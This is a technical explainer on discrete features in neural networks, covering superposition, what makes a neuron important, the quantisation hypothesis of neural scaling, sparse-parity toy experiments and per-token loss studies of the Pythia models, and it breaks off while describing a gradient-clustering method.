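# Discrete features in neural networks, and how the neurons that matter change as models grow

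## Neurons, features and what "discrete" can mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the function does some task well. Because nobody writes the network's knowledge in by hand, nobody fully knows what a trained network has learned or where in the parameters that knowledge is stored. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. One of its questions is whether the things a network learns are separate units, like entries on a list, or blend into each other. A related question is which of the network's internal components, called neurons, represent a given thing, and whether a network a hundred times larger uses the same kind of neuron for it.

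Most of the evidence comes from language models. A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss on one prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Measured in bits, the loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 1 for a probability of 1/2, and about 10 for a probability of 1/1000. Training lowers the average loss over a very large body of text.

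### Inside one layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Attention layers move information between token positions. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each position separately. They hold about two thirds of the parameters, according to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into next-token probabilities.

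An MLP layer is simple enough to write on one line. Call the incoming vector x. Each neuron u has an input vector vᵤ, an output vector wᵤ and a constant bᵤ, all fixed by training. The layer computes

MLP(x) = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₘwₘ, where nᵤ = g(vᵤ · x + bᵤ).

The dot product vᵤ · x is large when x points the same way as vᵤ, so it works as a pattern match. The function g is a nonlinearity. The simplest, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output of g, nᵤ, is the neuron's activation, which sets how much of wᵤ the layer adds to the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use "neuron" only for these values, one per coordinate, taken after the nonlinearity. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

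Most newer models use a slightly more complicated formula. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models with a gated layer called SwiGLU, which computes two dot products per neuron, puts one through the nonlinearity and multiplies the result by the other. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) counts each number in the product as one neuron's activation, and that number still multiplies a single output vector. Unlike a ReLU activation, a gated activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so a neuron can be "on" in two ways.

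It isn't obvious that a single neuron should mean anything. Without the nonlinearity g, the layer would be two matrix multiplications in a row. We could rotate the hidden vector after the first, undo the rotation inside the second, and get exactly the same output. Since this would change every coordinate without changing the model's behaviour, no coordinate could have a special meaning. With g, the rotation can change the output, because g acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the hidden vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the result depends on the choice of axes.

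Interpretability researchers call a set of axes like this a privileged basis. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a privileged basis encourages meanings to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, so in theory its coordinates are arbitrary, though in practice they are not entirely so. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each coordinate separately.

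### Features, and how to pack in too many of them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French". This is a working definition, but the field has no better one. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) list the unclear nature of features among the most significant open questions. Gurnee and colleagues settle for properties that most humans would recognise. In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and they admit that this is slightly circular. Their definition also assumes an answer to the question about size, namely that any property a small model spreads across several neurons gets its own neuron in a large enough model.

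A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. The distinction depends partly on how we choose to define features. A neuron that is active on French nouns and French verbs responds to one feature if we group them together, or to two if we count them separately.

In most accounts, a network represents a feature as a direction, meaning that the activations contain some multiple of a fixed vector when the feature is present. With as many dimensions as features, every feature's direction can be at right angles to all the others. In superposition, the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap.

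The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Space the directions evenly around a circle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

The dot product of the stored vector with a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature. If only A is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 each for B and C. The two −0.5 readings are interference, which arises because the dot product of any two of the directions is −0.5 instead of 0. The interference does no harm here, since a ReLU after the reading sets both values to zero. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.87), and each of them reads 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are present at strength 1, their vectors cancel, and the stored vector is the same as for an input with no features.

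So the scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together. If each one appears independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of all inputs, that share rises to 57%, which makes the packing useless.

Elhage and colleagues describe another arrangement of three features in two dimensions, with two features at opposite ends of one axis and the third on the other axis. The third feature can then always be read without interference, but the other two cancel when both occur. This works well if one feature matters much more than the other two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as the general pattern, in which common and important features tend to get directions without interference and rare ones share. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) identifies positive dot products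 as the harmful kind of overlap, because ReLU does not remove the false readings they cause.

High-dimensional spaces have far more room than two-dimensional ones, because the number of directions that can be almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons. In the example, the first coordinate is polysemantic because it is nonzero for all three features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two features in two dimensions are at right angles to each other but tilted 45 degrees from the axes, both coordinates respond to both features, even though there are as many dimensions as features. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is fundamentally true or only useful.

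If neurons are mixtures, researchers can look for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the vector has dimensions. Each entry is called a latent. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers often prefer this word to "feature", which already has too many meanings. The researcher chooses how many latents the dictionary has.

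### What "larger" means

Average loss falls with size in a regular way, and researchers call the regularity a scaling law. In the form that Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, use, it is

L(N) = L∞ + A · N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is a floor that no amount of scaling gets below, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Subtract the floor, plot both quantities on logarithmic axes, and the curve becomes a straight line with slope −α. The exponent is small. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts the effect of doubling the parameters at a factor of 0.95. At that rate, halving the loss takes between thirteen and fourteen doublings, or more than ten thousand times as many parameters.

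"Scale" can also mean the amount of training data D or the number of training steps S. Each has a power law with its own exponent, so a claim about what happens "with scale" is incomplete unless it specifies which kind of scale.

Many of the experiments use Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released for this kind of comparison. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same public text (about 300 billion tokens) in the same order, and saved 154 snapshots of each model as it trained. Researchers can compare the finished models to see the effect of N with the data and steps held fixed, or compare snapshots of one model to see what changes during training.

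The comparison is imperfect because depth and width both change between models. The 70-million-parameter model has 6 layers and a stream 512 numbers wide, while the 6.9-billion model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. With four neurons per dimension in each layer, they have about 12,000 and 524,000 neurons. Depth also doesn't rise steadily with size, since the 1-billion model has 16 layers and the 410-million model has 24. With only one training run per size, a difference between two models may be an accident of the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (2025) added nine more seeds at five sizes, but only from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The whole family is also small compared with OPT and BLOOM, two other open families of the same period, which went up to about 175 billion.

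### Three claims under one word

People who call features discrete can mean quite different things, and evidence for one meaning may be no evidence for another.

They may mean something about learning: a network either has a skill or lacks it. This is part of the quantisation hypothesis of Michaud and colleagues, who model pieces of knowledge as "either learned or not learned". (Machine-learning engineers also use "quantisation" for storing numbers at low precision, which is unrelated.)

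People who call a feature discrete may mean that the property of the input is either present or absent. A text is either in French or not, apart from some mixed cases, whereas how positive a review sounds is a matter of degree.

"Discrete" may also mean that a model's features could be listed one by one, however long the list, rather than forming a continuum. Chris Olah, in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), discusses feature manifolds, which are curves or surfaces in activation space along which a continuous quantity varies. He likens them to "an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features" and gives the days of the week as an example. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence that it uses a continuous representation rather than seven separate directions.

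Any one of these claims can fail while the other two hold. A network might get better at recognising French gradually over the whole of training, even though French is either present or absent in a text and "French" is one entry on a list. Another network might acquire, within a few training steps, a single direction for how positive a review is. That direction is one entry on a list, but positivity comes in degrees. A third network might acquire, just as abruptly, a circle of directions for the time of day. A sentence that gives a time gives only one, so each point on the circle is either present or absent. But the points don't form a list, because there is always another point between any two.

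The standard tools tend to give discrete results whether or not the underlying features are discrete. Gurnee and colleagues turned every feature they studied into a yes-or-no label, though they note that their methods extend easily to continuous quantities. A sparse autoencoder has a fixed number of latents, so it always produces a list, and it would split a continuous circle into latents that each cover an arc. Raw activations don't show whether a feature is discrete either. If a neuron's activation is 0.4 on one text and 0.9 on another, the first text may have less of the property the neuron responds to, or it may have the property in full but match the neuron's input vector less well.

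### Three ways for a neuron to be important

"Important" is also ambiguous. A neuron can be important because it predicts a feature. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the feature from a model's activations. A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons, so with k = 1 it picks out a single neuron. Probes find correlations, so a neuron may predict very well whether a text is French even if the model doesn't use that neuron.

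A neuron can also be important because the output depends on it. The basic test for this is ablation, in which researchers run the model on some text, replace the neuron's activation with another value, let the rest of the computation proceed as usual, and measure how much worse the prediction gets. The replacement may be zero, the neuron's average, or its activation on a different text, and the choice can change the result. If a neuron's activation is normally near 3, the later layers rarely received a zero from it in training, so some of the damage may come from the unusual input rather than the missing information. Ablating every neuron separately also takes a lot of computation. Attribution takes less, because it estimates every neuron's contribution at once from gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each activation. Ferrando and colleagues warn that plain gradients can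 be noisy and can saturate, though they are discussing the technique as applied to input tokens.

The formula for the layer shows why how well a neuron predicts a feature can differ from how much the model depends on that neuron. Prediction involves only the activation nᵤ, while the effect on the output depends on nᵤ times the output vector wᵤ and on what the later layers do with the sum. A neuron that perfectly indicates French has almost no effect on the output if its output vector is tiny. A neuron with the same activation on every text predicts no feature, yet the model may fail without its constant contribution. Ablation can also miss neurons that matter, because when two neurons do the same job, removing either one may have little effect, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

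Finally, a neuron can be important because it recurs across models. Elhage and colleagues list analogous neurons in different networks among the observations behind their work, and "Rosetta Neurons" are neurons whose activations match those of a neuron in a separately trained model. Recurrence is a reason to think that the data or the task produced the neuron, rather than chance in one training run, but it doesn't show that either model needs the neuron. Two models trained on the same text could both have a neuron that is active at line breaks, and both could predict the next token about as well without it.

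## A toy task that networks learn in discrete steps

Average loss falls smoothly as models grow, yet particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantisation hypothesis to explain both. If a network learns thousands of separate things, and each lowers the average loss by a tiny amount, the average will look smooth however abruptly the network learns each one.

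They call these things quanta, after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. A quantum can be a fact, an algorithm such as the one for adding two numbers, or some other basic skill. The hypothesis has three parts:

1. Many prediction problems break down into a list of quanta, and a network has either learned a given quantum or not. Its loss depends only on which ones it has learned.
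2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, which gives them a natural order, called the Q Sequence. A well-trained network learns them in that order, and scaling up gets it further along the sequence.
3. The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law.

If the claim about order is right, a large model has all the quanta of a small one, plus some rarer ones. Michaud and colleagues admit that scaling might instead completely change what networks learn.

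### Two earlier ideas

The closest earlier theory came from Marcus Hutter of DeepMind, whose *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) studied a learner that only memorises. Each example has one feature from an infinite list, and that feature determines the right answer. The learner answers correctly if it has seen the feature before and makes an error otherwise. If feature i appears in a share θᵢ of the data, the chance that it is missing from the first n examples and appears in the next is θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ. The expected error after n examples is the sum of these terms over all features.

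Very common features add almost nothing to this sum because the learner has nearly always seen them already, and very rare ones add little because they hardly ever turn up. According to Hutter, features with a frequency near 1/n matter most. If the frequencies follow a power law with exponent α + 1, the expected error falls as n^(−α/(α+1)).

This result depends on the long tail of rare features. With a finite number of equally common features, the error falls exponentially. With infinitely many features whose frequencies fall exponentially, the error is about 1/n, which is still much steeper than the curves people measure for large networks. Hutter also tried the theory on the first 20,469 words of a book, treating each distinct word as a feature. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well, though the error eventually fell faster because the vocabulary was finite. He calls the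 model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", and it doesn't cover the effect of model size.

The other idea came from Neel Nanda's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), a study of small networks learning tasks such as modular addition. Nanda describes a phase change as a loss curve shaped like a reversed S, in which the loss stays on a plateau, drops quickly and then levels off. He found phase changes in several small tasks and suggested an explanation based on circuits, which are groups of components that work together. Each component is of little use until the others exist in some form, so at first the gradient for improving it is weak. As the components improve, each one makes the others more useful, and learning speeds up.

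Nanda conjectured that phase changes are everywhere. He suggested that a large model contains many circuits that form at different times, so its smooth loss curve is the sum of many tiny phase changes, and that scaling laws might follow from the statistics of the circuits. He marked this as speculation. In the comments he also guessed that memorisation is not really discrete, because a network with more parameters would fit all its training examples slightly better, instead of fitting some perfectly and others not at all. If so, this would be a problem for the quantisation hypothesis, because Michaud and colleagues count facts among the quanta.

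### From use frequencies to a scaling law

To turn the hypothesis into a formula, number the quanta by how often predictions need them, starting with the most common. Quantum k has use frequency

pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / Z,

where α is a positive constant and Z is the number that makes all the frequencies add up to 1.

The derivation also makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that every prediction depends on at most one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such predictions monogenic, by analogy with traits that depend on a single gene. Without this assumption, we couldn't get the total loss by adding up the quanta one at a time. The second is that learning a quantum reduces the average loss on the predictions that need it from b to a, with the same a and b for all quanta.

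A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

Lₙ = a + (b − a) · (pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + pₙ₊₃ + …).

The sum in brackets is the share of predictions that need a quantum the network lacks. If the network learned everything, the sum would be zero and the loss would be a, so a is the floor L∞. The rest is the reducible loss. For large n, we can replace the sum with an integral of k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity, which equals n^(−α)/α. This gives

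Lₙ − L∞ ≈ (b − a)/(αZ) · n^(−α).

So a power law in the frequencies produces a power law in the loss, with an exponent smaller by one.

For example, when α = 1, the three most common quanta account for 61%, 15% and 7% of predictions. After the network learns ten quanta, 5.8% of the original reducible loss remains. This falls to 3.0% after twenty and 1.5% after forty, so doubling the number of quanta learned roughly halves the remaining reducible loss.

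The exponents for language models are far smaller. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for how the loss of the Pythia models falls with the number of parameters. If α = 0.083, doubling the number of quanta reduces the reducible loss by only 1 − 2^(−0.083), or about 5.6%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, times as many quanta. Even a network with the first million quanta would still have about 30% of its initial reducible loss, because very rare quanta account for so much of the total use.

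The assumption of a constant gain is not critical. Suppose a network without a given quantum can only guess a token from its overall frequency. It then does worse on rare tokens than on common ones, so learning a rare quantum lowers the loss more on the tokens that use it. This adds a term proportional to n^(−α) · log n to the formula, and the line on logarithmic axes bends slightly. Michaud and colleagues tried a few such variations, and all gave exact or approximate power laws.

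### Parameters, data and training steps

Nobody can directly set n, the number of quanta a network learns. To get a scaling law in a quantity that engineers control, we need to know how n depends on that quantity.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, C, and that only the number of parameters limits learning. A network with N parameters can then learn n = N/C quanta. Since n is proportional to N, the reducible loss falls as N^(−α).

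For data, they assume that the network needs to see some fixed number of relevant examples, τ, before it can learn a quantum. A training set of D examples contains about D·pₖ that use quantum k, so the last quantum the network can learn is the one for which D·pₙ = τ. Solving for n gives

n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)),

and the reducible loss therefore falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). This is Hutter's exponent. His learner corresponds to τ = 1, and a much larger threshold makes the results less dependent on which examples happen to be in the training set.

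When data is unlimited, the number of training steps limits what the network learns. The number of steps needed to learn a quantum is assumed to be proportional to 1/pₖ, because a rarer quantum has a proportionally weaker training signal. The algebra is the same as for data, so the exponent for the number of steps S is also α/(α+1).

The exponents for data and training steps are smaller than the exponent for parameters because each new quantum is rarer than the last, so it takes more data and more steps to learn. Doubling the parameters doubles the number of quanta the network can learn. But with α = 0.4, quantum 200 is about 2.6 times as rare as quantum 100, so learning twice as many quanta takes about 2.6 times as much data. Doubling the data adds only about 64% more quanta.

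These derivations treat parameters and data as separate limits, with n set by whichever runs out first. Michaud and colleagues note that this is unrealistic, since larger networks also learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) replaces the two limits with a joint formula that makes the number of quanta depend on both model size and the amount of unique data. The formula interpolates smoothly between the two limiting cases but doesn't derive how model size and data interact.

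### Multitask sparse parity

To see whether real networks can behave like this, Michaud and colleagues invented a task, multitask sparse parity, for which they knew the quanta in advance. The network receives a string of bits and has to output the parity of a few of them, with the subtask determining which ones. The parity is 0 if those bits contain an even number of ones and 1 if they contain an odd number.

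Take a tiny version with three subtasks and six task bits. The answer to subtask 1 is the parity of task bits 1 and 4, for subtask 2 it is the parity of bits 2 and 5, and for subtask 3 of bits 3 and 6. Three control bits at the front show which subtask applies. One possible input is

010 110100.

The second control bit is on, so the answer is the parity of task bits 2 and 5. These are 1 and 0, so the answer is 1. If we change only the control bits, to 100, the answer is the parity of task bits 1 and 4. Both are 1, so the answer is 0.

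The network must learn from examples which task bits go with each control bit. Each subtask has its own solution, so each one serves as a quantum.

The real experiment had 500 subtasks and 100 task bits. Each subtask used the parity of 3 task bits, which could be any of 161,700 possible groups. The experimenters chose the task bits at random but made the subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask made up about 35% of the inputs and the rarest about one in 17,000.

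They trained MLPs with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. To vary the number of parameters, they used hidden layers of 10 to 500 neurons and trained on fresh batches of 20,000 examples. A single run of this kind also showed how the loss changed with the number of steps. To vary the amount of data, they kept the width fixed and trained repeatedly on sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples, measuring each network at the point where its average test loss was lowest.

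The total loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law, as parameters, data and training steps increased. But the loss on each subtask stayed on a plateau and then dropped towards zero, at a different point for each subtask, roughly in order of frequency. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) measures this smoothing in a similar parity task, where the transition in the total loss was 22.6 times as broad as the transition for the median subtask.

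The results for parameters were noisier than those for data. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's random starting point may influence which quanta it learns. All the data runs used the same seed and network size, so they didn't have this source of noise. If the starting point does have this effect, the Q Sequence is only an approximate guide to what a network of a given size has learned, even though the task was designed to have such a sequence.

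### Why the measured exponents were off

The curves were close to power laws, but their exponents often differed from the predictions. The exponent for parameters was below α when α was small and above it when α was large. For data, the curves were steeper than predicted when α was small, although the number of subtasks learned grew roughly as predicted if the count included those learned after the point of lowest average loss.

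The clearest mismatch was in training steps, where the predicted exponent for α = 0.4 is 0.29 and the measured one was about 0.45. Networks learned rare subtasks faster than expected, with learning time proportional to pₖ^(−0.81) instead of pₖ^(−1). This explains only part of the gap, because using 0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to 0.35. Some of the rest may come from the limited number of subtasks. The derivation assumes infinitely many quanta, whereas here the loss reaches zero once the network has learned all 500 subtasks, which steepens the curve.

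To study why networks learn rare tasks sooner than their frequency would suggest, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and rapid progress on it started only after the network had finished learning the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

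Their explanation involves the training algorithm. In plain gradient descent, the size of each update is proportional to the gradient, so a task that is ten times as rare does take about ten times as long. Adam rescales the updates. In an extreme version of Adam, each parameter moves by a fixed amount in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. The common task determines nearly all the signs until the network has learned it. Then the common task's gradient vanishes, and the rarer task gets full-sized updates even though its gradient is small.

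If the network learned its tasks one after another, spending equal time on each, n would be proportional to S and the exponent for steps would be α. Liu and colleagues repeated the 500-subtask experiment with different Adam settings and found that the exponents depended on them. With the best settings, the exponents mostly fell between α/(α+1) and α. For α = 0.4, that range is 0.29 to 0.4, slightly below the 0.45 that Michaud and colleagues had measured.

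So the frequencies of the quanta don't determine the scaling exponents by themselves. Tasks can also compete for updates during training, even when their solutions are unrelated.

### How sudden is sudden?

The derivation treats each quantum as either learned or not learned, and leaves out how a network gets from one state to the other. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* with a model that can be solved by hand. In it, the strength of each skill is the product of two trainable numbers, loosely like a signal passing through two layers. While both numbers are small, changing either one barely changes the skill's strength. As one number grows, changes to the other have more effect, so learning accelerates, much as Nanda had described.

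With unlimited data, the strength of skill k after training time T, as a fraction of its full strength, is

1 / (1 + (1/r − 1) · e^(−c·pₖ·T)),

where r is the fraction it starts from and c is a constant. This is an S-shaped curve. Every skill follows the same curve, except that a skill that is half as frequent takes twice as long over every part of it. When neither data nor parameters are the bottleneck, the total loss falls as T^(−α/(α+1)), so here the exponent comes out of the training dynamics and doesn't need a separate assumption about learning time.

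Nam and colleagues define computation as N times T. In their model, the best use of a fixed budget of computation is also to train just long enough to learn the rarest skill the network has room for. T is then proportional to N^(α+1), and the loss falls with computation as a power law with exponent α/(α+2).

Nam and colleagues compared their formula with a real network learning five parity subtasks. After they fitted one constant to a network trained on a single subtask, the formula predicted all five learning curves fairly well. The constant in effect slows their model down by a factor of 22. They needed it because the model has the skills built in, while a real network has to find the right bits first.

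In the formula, learning a skill is more gradual than flipping a switch. If a skill starts at a thousandth of its full strength and reaches 10% after 1,000 steps, it reaches 90% after about 1,930 steps. This looks like a sharp jump on the logarithmic axes of a scaling plot, but the skill has spent nearly half of that time between 10% and 90%. Treating skills as either learned or not learned is a good approximation when there are hundreds of them and their frequencies differ by factors of thousands, but it doesn't accurately describe how a network learns any one skill.

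### What the experimenters put in by hand

Multitask sparse parity shows that real networks, trained in the ordinary way, can have a smooth scaling curve that is the average of many abrupt improvements. A smooth curve is therefore not evidence for or against discrete learning, since gradual improvement on every subtask would also produce one.

Michaud and colleagues gave the toy data the right structure themselves, so the experiment can't show that text or images have it. They made the subtask frequencies follow a power law. They also labelled every input with its subtask, whereas a sentence doesn't come with a label for the skill needed to predict its next word. They then looked for quanta in the Pythia language models, where the evidence is much less clear.

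The choice of parity also makes abrupt learning likely. A network that has found two of the three relevant bits can't use them to do better than chance, because the third bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and changing it flips the answer. In many other skills, partial knowledge helps. For example, someone who knows half the rules of French spelling will spell a lot of words correctly.

Finally, the subtasks are independent, so a network never has to solve one before it can solve another. Michaud and colleagues suggest that real quanta may depend on each other in a hierarchy, in which case frequency of use alone would not determine the order of learning. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) similarly criticizes work on the hypothesis for usually treating skills as separate contributions that add up.

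Some later toy tasks include dependencies. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* also has a version of sparse parity in which the network has to combine the results of several small parities, using a logical operation whose result depends on the order in which they are combined. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) starts with data in which small groups of symbols form larger units according to hidden rules. A network can't infer the lowest-level rules until it has seen enough examples to detect the correlations they produce, and its error follows an S-shaped curve as the training set grows. A hierarchy of rules alone doesn't produce a power law, so the frequencies still matter when skills build on one another.

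## Do language models learn discrete skills?

A language model might need only one fact to predict the word after "The capital of France is", or it might also need some grammar and a guess about the kind of document. The text doesn't show which, so Michaud and colleagues had to look for indirect signs of quanta, or discrete skills, in the Pythia models. They checked whether the loss on individual tokens drops suddenly as models get larger, and whether tokens form groups that seem to rely on the same parts of the network.

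### Losses on ten million tokens

They ran seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of held-out text and recorded the loss on each token. The models have between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, excluding embedding parameters, which convert tokens to vectors and back. EleutherAI counts those parameters when it names the models, so the smallest is Pythia-70M and the largest of the seven is Pythia-6.9B.

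Michaud and colleagues estimated the exponent of 0.083 for model size from the first six of these models, each trained once. They left out the largest model because it doesn't fit the power law. The exponent is close to the 0.076 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

Losses close to zero are by far the most common, and larger models have more of them, but they add very little to the average loss. Most of the average comes from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability between 1/32 and about 1/1000.

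A network trained on the parity task has almost no loss on some inputs and does no better than chance on the rest, with a loss of 1 bit, so a histogram of its losses has two peaks. The Pythia histograms don't have two peaks, so we can't tell from the losses alone which tokens a model has "learned". The lack of two peaks doesn't rule out quanta, because the loss from guessing can be far higher on a rare word than on a common one, and some words stay unpredictable however good the model is.

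The theory also relates the exponents to each other. If α is 0.083, it predicts that loss falls as training steps increase, with an exponent of α/(α+1), or 0.077. Michaud and colleagues measured exponents between 0.037 and 0.06 for the Pythia models, so the loss fell more slowly than predicted. On the parity task, it had fallen faster than predicted. They also compared parameter and data exponents from other groups' earlier studies, but found these too messy to support or contradict the theory.

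### Monogenic and polygenic tokens

Curves of per-token loss against model size vary in shape from token to token. On some tokens, the loss stays high and then drops at one size, while on most it falls at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret the tokens with abrupt curves as monogenic, meaning that they need one quantum, and those with gradual curves as polygenic, meaning that they benefit from many.

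This interpretation protects the hypothesis from refutation. Suppose the loss on some token is 8 bits in the smallest model and falls by 1 bit with each of the six larger ones. We can explain this with six quanta worth 1 bit each. If there were sixty larger models and the loss fell a little with each, we could explain that with sixty smaller quanta. Enough small drops can add up to any falling curve, so no falling curve can be evidence against the hypothesis, even though every sudden drop seems to support it.

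Michaud and colleagues say that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete underneath. They add that it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process than to assume that predicting most tokens depends on many discrete skills.

The abrupt curves are not secure evidence either. Each has only one point per model size, from a single training run at that size. If the loss on a token varies from run to run, an unlucky run at one size followed by a lucky run at the next will look like a sudden drop. Michaud and colleagues' examples are extreme cases, and among 10 million tokens even a one-in-100,000 coincidence should occur about 100 times.

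They suggest training several models with different random seeds at each size. Averaging over seeds should remove a drop that was only noise. The individual runs would be even more informative. If a model either has a quantum or lacks it, near the critical size some runs should have a low loss on the token and others a high one, with few in between. If learning is gradual, all the runs should be in the middle. The average can't distinguish these cases, because five runs at 8 bits and five at 0 bits have the same average as ten runs at 4 bits. The extra seeds in *PolyPythias* would be enough to try this on the smaller models.

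### Following tokens through training

Training checkpoints give more points per curve than model sizes do. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They recorded its loss on a fixed set of validation tokens as training went on, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each token:

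loss at step a ≈ ℓ + Δ · [1 − σ(λ(a − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here ℓ is the loss after the drop, Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its steepness, and τ, the token's learning time, is the step at the drop's midpoint.

In three runs with different seeds, the loss on the paper's example tokens dropped at similar times. When tokens were aligned by learning time, early and late drops had similar shapes. Many tokens were learned early and progressively fewer later, roughly following a power law. Placing one typical drop at each measured learning time and adding them up closely reproduced the rate at which the total loss fell. The paper reports the same for the amount of data and for model size, using more than 110 runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

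This is good evidence that a smooth total loss can hide fairly sudden changes on single tokens in a real language model, but it is weaker evidence for quanta. The formula allows only one drop per token, so a token that improves at three separate points still gets a single learning time. A good fit also doesn't imply a sudden drop, because the fitted curve takes about 4.4/λ steps to go from 10% to 90% of the way down, and a small enough λ will fit a very slow decline.

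If all the drops are short compared with the whole run, their sum will follow the distribution of their midpoints, whatever shape the drops have. So the successful reconstruction of the total loss mainly confirms that the drops are short and that late ones are about the same size as early ones.

A model could learn a spelling rule and a fact about Norway at the same step, so equal learning times do not imply a shared skill. A more direct test would be to find tokens that need the same skill and check whether their losses drop together.

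Wang and colleagues used learning times to make validation loss fall 11% faster, by giving more weight to text whose tokens had learning times within a chosen stretch of training.

### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) documents abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Srivastava and colleagues found more in a large benchmark paper the same year. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) objects that the jumps may come from how researchers score the answers.

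Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens and the scorer gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time, independently, gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token, the score is 11%. At 90% it is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. The model's per-token accuracy improves steadily, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply.

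All-or-nothing scoring can't explain the abrupt Pythia curves, because the loss gives partial credit. Raising the probability of the correct token from 1/1000 to 1/500 lowers the loss by 1 bit, even though the model would still almost never produce that token. But the objection does weaken the argument that sudden abilities are evidence of discrete skills, since all-or-nothing scoring would produce the same jumps without discrete skills.

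Michaud and colleagues can fit both kinds of result into their theory. An ability appears suddenly if it needs one quantum, or several close together in the Q Sequence, and improves steadily if it needs quanta spread throughout the sequence. This explanation has the same weakness as the one for gradual token curves, unless there is an independent way to find out which quanta an ability needs.

### Sorting tokens by their gradients

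Michaud and colleagues did propose an independent way to find quanta, which they call Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG). The gradient of the loss on a token lists how much that loss would change if we changed each parameter slightly. If a model uses the same machinery to predict two tokens, then changing that machinery should affect both predictions in similar ways, so their gradients should be similar. The procedure has five steps:

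1. Choose 10,000 tokens that the model predicts confidently and correctly, with a probability above about 90%. Leave out those that end a three-token sequence found earlier in the same text, because the model can predict these by copying. Such tokens are very common, and in early experiments the method had trouble grouping them.
2. For each token, compute the gradient with respect to the parameters in the attention and MLP layers, and write it as one long vector.
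3. Divide each vector by its length, so that only its direction matters.
4. Compare every pair of tokens. The dot product c of two normalised gradients is the cosine of the angle between them, and the angular similarity is 1 − arccos(c)/π. It is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for gradients at right angles and 0 for opposite ones.
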